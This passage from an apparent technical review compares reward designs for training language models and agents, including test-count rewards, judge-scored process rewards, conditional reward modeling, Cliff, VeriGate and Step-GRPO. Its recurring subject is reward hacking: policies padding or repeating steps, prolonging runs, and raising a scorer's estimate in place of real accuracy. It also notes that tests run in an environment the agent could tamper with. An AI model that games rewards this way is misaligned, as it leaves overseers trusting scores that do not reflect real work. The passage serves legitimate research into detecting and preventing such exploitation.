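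The most detailed account of test credit for agents comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, who trained a 122-billion-parameter model to operate a command line. In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, the model solved 47.2% of the 89 tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. That was less than the 49.4% of a version trained only on example solutions. They then switched to a reward of

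number of tests passed / 20

The reward depends on the number of tests passed instead of the share passed because the harder tasks have more tests. Passing 10 of 20 tests on a hard task and 2 of 4 on an easy one are both 50%, but the first usually takes much more work. Counting tests gives the first a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.1.

The fixed denominator keeps the reward per passed test constant. If each run's passed tests were divided by the highest number in the batch, a run that passes 7 tests would get 0.35 when the best run passes 20 and 0.20 when the best run passes 35. One exceptional run would lower the reward of every other run in the batch. The value model would also be trained on different rewards for the same work from one batch to the next. The denominator of 20 is close to the 90th percentile of tests per task in the training set, where the median is 4.

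This reward has no bonus for finishing, so the twentieth test on a 20-test task is worth 0.05, the same as the first. It also has no discounting, so extra turns don't reduce the total reward until the run reaches a limit, and the policy gains by continuing as long as it might pass another test. Yang and colleagues saw turn counts grow out of control in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model. A penalty on length didn't solve the problem, and runs grew past 50 turns.

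For the 122-billion-parameter model, they used the plain test count as the reward and monitored the number of turns. Turns per run doubled from about 10 to 21 and levelled off after training step 60, while the benchmark score kept rising to 64.0%. They conclude that the extra turns were useful. The plateau and the rising score support this, but the improvement over the pass-or-fail run is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the two runs also differed in their tasks and starting model.

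Before training began, a language model also filtered out tasks with weak or leaked tests. The tests still run inside the environment that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering.

### Rewards for turns that a judge finds sensible

Many tasks have no tests. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They built four kinds of task from 49 films: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions (the "fine cut"). The agent had up to 100 turns and a limited context, and a missing result scored zero.

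The outcome reward came from comparison with the released trailer, from a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) or from both, depending on the task. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn three times, giving +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit, 0 for routine file operations and −1 for errors.

When the process reward had a fixed weight of 0.5, it kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films outside the training set, averaged over four attempts per task. A run counts as cut off if it reached its limit on turns, context or output.

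| Training | Overall score | Shot choice | Fine cut | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

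The fixed-weight policy kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. On shot choice it scored 0.482, about the same as the 0.478 from selecting every available shot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it overused behaviours that had helped at first, such as inspecting images, reasoning and reflecting.

The number of turns seems to matter more than reflection. The policy whose process weight fell to zero reflected more often, showing signs of self-correction in 36.0% of its turns, compared with 24.8% for the fixed-weight policy. It also looked at nearly as many images per run (130 compared with 144), but it took far fewer turns and usually finished.

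The way the trainer assigns credit could explain why the fixed-weight policy didn't finish. The trainer compares each turn's score with those of the other runs at the same turn number. Suppose that at turn 40, seven of eight runs inspect another clip and earn +1, while the eighth writes its final answer, which the judge scores as a routine file operation. After weighting, the finishing turn gets a process advantage of about −1.2. Training then discourages finishing at that point unless the run's outcome is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. The rule against repetition wouldn't help much, because it applied only when the same command gave the same output three turns in a row, and an agent can avoid that by looking at a slightly different frame.

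The remedy kept the weight at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it to about 0.06 by update 25 and to zero by update 30. This schedule gave the best overall score, but most of its advantage over the outcome reward alone came from the fine cut, where the score rose by 45%. On the other three tasks, the two policies averaged 0.568 and 0.559. Fine-cut runs are longer and contain a more even mix of good and bad turns, so a single score for the whole run gives less information about each turn.

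The researchers chose the window for reducing the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run deteriorate, and continued from that run's checkpoint at update 20. They trained only one policy per setting. Using the method on a new task would require another signal for when to start reducing the weight, such as a rise in the share of runs cut off.

### Unfinished runs

In text-only mathematics, padding a correct solution usually leaves the answer correct, unless the response reaches the token limit. For agents, extra turns take the place of useful work. On the three shorter kinds of editing task, the fixed-weight policy took 70 to 85 turns, while the outcome-only policy took 32 to 38. On the fine cut, the untrained model already took 87 turns, so the process reward had little room to lengthen runs. That may be why the fine cut was the only task on which the fixed weight beat the outcome reward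 alone.

T1 also became slower, averaging 94 turns per benchmark task, up from 32 for its starting version. On six tasks it failed, it ran out of time after 164 to 473 turns, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, used 6 to 40. This comparison is rough because the two models ran with different settings. The extra turns helped most on medium-difficulty tasks, where T1 solved 78% and its starting version solved 58%. On hard tasks, T1 solved 33% and its starting version solved 30%.

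A policy's turn count can rise for reasons other than reward exploitation. In another of Yang and colleagues' runs, the average rose from 22 to 30 because the software that condensed the agent's history failed in 98.3% of its attempts at a full summary, so the agent forgot what it had done and repeated it. A length penalty would have punished the repetition without restoring the memory, so they recommend checking what the agent remembers before changing the reward.

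T1's trainer avoids waiting for slow runs by starting more runs than it needs and cancelling those still going when the batch is full. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561. A cancelled run contributes nothing to the update, so the policy receives no penalty for whatever made the run slow.

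## Does tying step rewards to the final answer remove the incentive?

Lowering the weight of a process reward partway through training, as in the film-editing experiment, limits the damage without changing which behaviour the reward favours. Another approach is to limit each step's reward according to the final answer, which in several experiments greatly reduced the reward a model could gain by adding steps. But each method still leaves some other way to exploit the reward, and most need known answers, which dense rewards were supposed to make less necessary.

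### Scoring a step by its chance of being the first mistake

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a scorer to estimate h, the probability that a step is the first wrong one, assuming that every earlier step was right. They call the method conditional reward modeling. The reward for step t is

r_t = log(1 − h_t)

A step that can't be a mistake earns 0, and any other step earns a negative reward. Multiplying 1 − h over all the steps gives the estimated probability that the whole solution is right, including the final answer, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability.

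Suppose the scorer gives the four steps of the flawed pencil solution h values of 0.01, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The rewards are then −0.01, −0.92, −0.11 and −0.05, and their total of −1.08 corresponds to a 34% chance that the solution is right. Copying step 1 adds another −0.01, so padding slightly lowers the total. Splitting a step doesn't change the total if the scorer is consistent, because the chances for the two halves multiply to the chance for the whole. As in PURE, a mistake lowers the return of its own step and every step before it. Step 1 therefore has a return of −1.08, while step 3, which comes after the mistake in step 2, has a return of −0.16.

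Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with the log-probability as the potential. As in PRIME, the total includes the scorer's estimate for the finished solution, and their main runs use no other reward. The "outcome" that limits the step rewards is therefore a prediction, and a policy can still gain by raising that prediction instead of its accuracy. Any reply that the scorer gives no chance of containing a mistake earns the highest possible total, zero, and this might include a reply that says only "Thank you."

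The scorer's training labels seem to matter as much as the formula. The full method trains on both the correctness of the final answer and the position of the first wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested a scorer trained without the position labels by having it pick the best of several answers to MATH problems. Its accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128. With both kinds of label, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. A scorer that does worse with more candidates is overrating some wrong solutions, so the link to the outcome wasn't enough by itself to prevent this.

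For the reinforcement-learning test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without known answers and compared an ordinary PRM, PQM (which learns to rank the steps within a solution), and the conditional reward. With the first two, the reward rose quickly, responses became very long and repetitive, and accuracy fell. Repetition, measured as the share of two-word or three-word sequences that had already appeared, came close to its maximum. One policy, asked how many residents of a town own four kinds of object, stopped working on the problem and repeatedly wrote that it would find the values of a function on an interval. The conditional reward produced no such collapse.

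The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Six benchmarks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| PURE, PRM scores only | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Conditional reward | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Known answers only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
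| PURE with known answers | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward with known answers | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

Training with the conditional reward solved eight more problems on MATH and four more on the AIME than training with known answers, so the gain is plausible but small. Adding known answers to the conditional reward lowered the AIME score by three problems, which shows how noisy that benchmark is.

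Zhang and colleagues also took the logarithm of the ordinary PRM and PQM scores, which caps their totals at zero too. Responses collapsed to very short ones, the usual result of summing negative rewards. The conditional reward has the same form but stayed stable, so its advantage must come mainly from the scorer. A third variant used 1 − h without the logarithm. Its rewards are positive, so it should have favoured long responses. Responses still collapsed to short ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

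### Crediting a wrong answer up to its first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops step scores and uses a stronger language model, the teacher, to find the first mistake in each wrong response. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If its answer fails the automatic check, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO for that problem. Otherwise, the teacher compares each response with its own solution and identifies the first wrong sentence.

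The trainer starts from GRPO's two advantages, A⁺ for right responses and A⁻ for wrong ones, and gives each token one of three values:

- Right response: A⁺ − b
- Wrong response, before the first mistake: λA⁺ − b
- Wrong response, from the first mistake on: A⁻ − b

The weight λ sets how much credit a valid beginning gets, and b is set so that the advantages average zero over the group's tokens. In the example below, two of eight responses are correct, all eight have the same length, and each wrong response makes its first mistake halfway through.

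| Tokens | GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right response | +1.73 | +1.52 | +1.19 | +0.87 |
| Wrong response, before the mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 | +0.32 | +0.87 |
| Wrong response, after the mistake | −0.58 | −0.79 | −1.12 | −1.44 |

At λ = 1, a valid sentence gets as much credit in a wrong response as in a right one, so a policy could collect credit by writing safe sentences and putting off the difficult part. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out.

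The first is that a right response must have a higher total advantage than any wrong one. The hardest case is a wrong response that stays valid almost to the token limit. Comparing its total with that of a right response of typical length shows that the condition holds if λ is smaller than the typical length divided by the limit. Right responses in the reported runs were about 30% as long as the limit, so any λ below about 0.3 meets this condition.

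The second condition is that a wrong response must not gain by lengthening its valid part, which requires λA⁺ − b to be zero or less. They measured b at about 0.05 and A⁺ at 1.73, which limits λ to about 0.03, so they set λ to zero in the main experiments. They add that training doesn't strictly need this condition, because real reasoning that delays a mistake deserves credit and only padding is a problem. The teacher then has to separate the two, but its instructions are to treat repetitive or incoherent text as a mistake and not to flag a step for being unnecessary or wordy. The method therefore penalises loops but still credits padding that is coherent and not repetitive.

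Setting λ to zero doesn't guarantee the second condition, because b can be negative. Suppose the two right responses are 300 tokens long and the six wrong ones are 1,000 tokens long, each with a mistake at token 200. Then b is −0.26, and every valid token in a wrong response gets +0.26. Han and colleagues set this case aside because the group as a whole then pushes towards shorter text.

They derive that overall push from the credit that each response's final, stopping token receives. If s is the valid share of wrong responses and μ the share of responses that are right, training lengthens text when

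(length of right responses) / (length of wrong responses) > 1 − s × (1 + λ(1 − μ)/μ)

GRPO corresponds to s = 0, so it lengthens text only if right responses are longer than wrong ones. In the example above, Cliff at λ = 0 lengthens text if right responses are more than half as long as wrong ones. At λ = 1, the ratio of their lengths only has to exceed −1, so Cliff always lengthens text. Responses that reach the token limit get no credit for a valid beginning, because the teacher might find no mistake in a long, unfinished attempt.

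The measurements partly fit. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and response length were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7 | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0 | 1,959 |

Responses were much longer at λ = 1, as predicted, but accuracy was still above GRPO's. Han and colleagues call this length hacking but don't report how much of the extra text was padding. The position of the first mistake in wrong responses is better evidence against an exploit at λ = 0. It moved to about halfway through the response within 50 updates and stayed there, whereas a policy that padded its valid sentences should have kept moving it later. The gain also doesn't come just from having a teacher, since accuracy was 62.4% when the teacher only marked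 whole responses as right or wrong.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Clip and Delta change step rewards on every problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead leaves GRPO unchanged whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses a PRM only when all eight sampled answers are wrong and GRPO would provide no learning signal. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model got no right answers on 46% of MATH problems before training and on 40% after one pass through the data.

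The gate confines the exploit to problems the policy can't solve, but on those problems the incentive to pad returns. Each step's advantage is the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised over the group. Suppose every step in a group scores 0.9, and seven responses have five steps while one has fifteen. The long response gets positive advantages on its first eleven steps, up to +3.0 on the opening step. The short ones get +0.14 on the opening step and negative advantages on the rest. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if the policy shifts or rescales every summed reward in a group equally, but the proof doesn't cover padding in one response, which changes only that response's sums.

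The gate itself probably did most of the work. Accuracy for the smaller model on 500 MATH problems was:

| Reward | No gate (%) | With gate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 39.8 | – |
| Product of step scores | 14.2 | 39.6 |
| Summed later step scores (VeriGate) | 34.0 | 41.6 |

The headline improvement over GRPO, about 20%, is an average of relative gains. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points across six benchmarks for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and much of it comes from one small competition benchmark.

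Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation more directly than the other groups did. They trained policies on problems that GRPO had failed to learn, then scored the results with a second PRM not used in training. The policy rewarded with the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the second one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had learned less that was specific to the training PRM. However, each policy solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

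### Removing the bonus for wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep process scores on every problem but limit what a wrong answer can gain from them. They average each response's step scores, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. If the response is wrong, they then subtract the average score of the group's wrong responses. In one example, a fluent wrong solution scores 0.736 and the group's wrong responses average 0.643, so the solution's bonus drops to 0.093.

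They argue that this centring reduces noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. That would be true of a baseline subtracted from every response. But a bonus shared by all the wrong responses makes wrong answers more likely, so removing it changes what training favours. It also widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong responses, because right responses keep their full score. This may be why a variant that subtracted one average from the whole group scored 63.8% on MATH, against 74.1%.

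With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight responses per problem, accuracy on MATH was 74.9% with centring, 67.8% without it and 68.4% with an outcome-only method. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the drop without centring to exploitation, but their evidence is weak. Without centring, responses grew by 10% on one benchmark and 2% on MATH, and shrank by 3% on another, and they report no direct measure of padding or of overrated answers. The method's design still leaves some room for exploitation. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the ranking by process score is the only signal, as in VeriGate. When all are right, every response gets a bonus that grows with its process score.

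In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues add the format, correctness and step scores, weighted 1:4:3. Their contribution is how they merge the step scores into one number. They take a weighted average that gives more weight to higher-scoring and earlier steps, then divide it by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.718.

This formula has two weaknesses that the paper doesn't discuss. First, high-scoring steps get high weights, so bad steps barely affect the reward. At the temperature used, a four-step solution scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gives its wrong last step less than 1% of the weight. It earns 0.469, compared with 0.472 if all four steps scored 0.9. Second, the division favours merging steps. Ten steps at 0.9 earn 0.35, while the same work written as one step at 0.9 earns 0.69. At the stated ratio, that difference is about a quarter of the reward for a right answer.

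In Li and colleagues' comparison, responses kept growing when the step scores were combined by minimum, mean or maximum, but shrank late in training with the attention weights. They interpret this as resistance to reward hacking, but the division by ln(n + e) would shorten responses anyway, so either could explain the change in length. Accuracy was also better with the attention weights, which is stronger evidence that the weights help.

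### How hard the tests were

A method that works in a short run may still fail later. PURE, for example, collapsed at update 270 when trained on PRM scores alone. The table compares the tests.

| Method | Policy size (billions of parameters) | Length of training | Evidence about exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional reward | 7 | Not stated in the description of the set-up | Reward, repetition, length and accuracy tracked together |
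| Cliff | About 4 | 200 updates | Length and position of the first mistake |
| VeriGate | 1.5 and 7 | 900 and 800 steps | Step scores compared with correctness and a second PRM |
| Centring of wrong answers | 1.5 and 7 | Not stated in the description of the set-up | Accuracy and length with and without centring |
| Step-GRPO | 1.5 | 3,300 steps | Accuracy and length under several ways of combining scores |

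Step counts aren't comparable across these experiments because the batch sizes differ. Each Cliff update used 768 responses and each PURE update used 512, while Step-GRPO's batch of 8 with 4 responses per question comes to about 32 per update. On that count, Step-GRPO's 3,300 steps covered roughly 106,000 responses, fewer than the 138,000 that PURE's policy had generated when it collapsed. None of these experiments used a policy with more than 7 billion parameters.

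### What the known answer costs, and what it misses

VeriGate, Step-GRPO and the centring method need a known answer to every training problem. PURE needed answers for only a tenth of its problems, although that wasn't always enough, and PRIME uses answers to keep updating its scorer. These methods can make better use of problems that already have answers, but they don't extend training to problems without them. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using tool feedback or learned evaluators in place of known answers. With a learned evaluator, however, the model could again exploit the scorer.

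Cliff can run without known answers if the teacher is good enough. When Han and colleagues stopped checking the teacher's own solutions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points with a frontier model as teacher and by 1.3 to 1.9 points with two open models of about 30 billion parameters. The check probably helps because teachers judge less accurately when their reference solution is wrong. In a test on 100 solutions, all three teachers judged more than 90 correctly when given a correct reference solution, but 51, 60 and 81 when given a deliberately wrong one.

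Rewarding specific intermediate results can require a known solution as well as the final answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports an experiment on a single AIME problem, counting the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A language model gave a 7-billion-parameter policy credit for reaching any of five milestones in the known solution, with each later milestone worth exponentially more. The trained policy solved the problem in 92% of attempts, compared with 10% for a policy rewarded only for the right answer.

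The same dense reward also rose in another copy of the model, which the researchers had trained to avoid the correct answer. The reward climbed to about 0.6, but the model solved the problem in none of 128 attempts. The researchers interpret the rise as partial relearning, which is reasonable because the milestones came from a real solution, but someone monitoring only the reward would have seen steady progress.

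Checking against a known answer also can't expose bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. One response in Han and colleagues' examples counts the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. In two of its four cases, it fails to exclude zero as the first digit, and in the other two it applies that restriction where it isn't needed. The errors of +25, −25, −25 and +25 cancel, so the total of 450 is correct.

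Conditional reward modeling builds this blind spot into its training by treating every step as correct when the final answer is right, so the scorer learns to rate all four of those miscounts as sound. VeriGate also gives such a response full credit, because it doesn't use the PRM when a group contains a right answer. Cliff's teacher caught the error. During training, the teachers agreed with the answer check on 85% to 90% of responses, and in many of the disagreements the teacher rejected a response that had passed the check. Han and colleagues attribute these rejections to flawed reasoning, but they don't report how many were justified.
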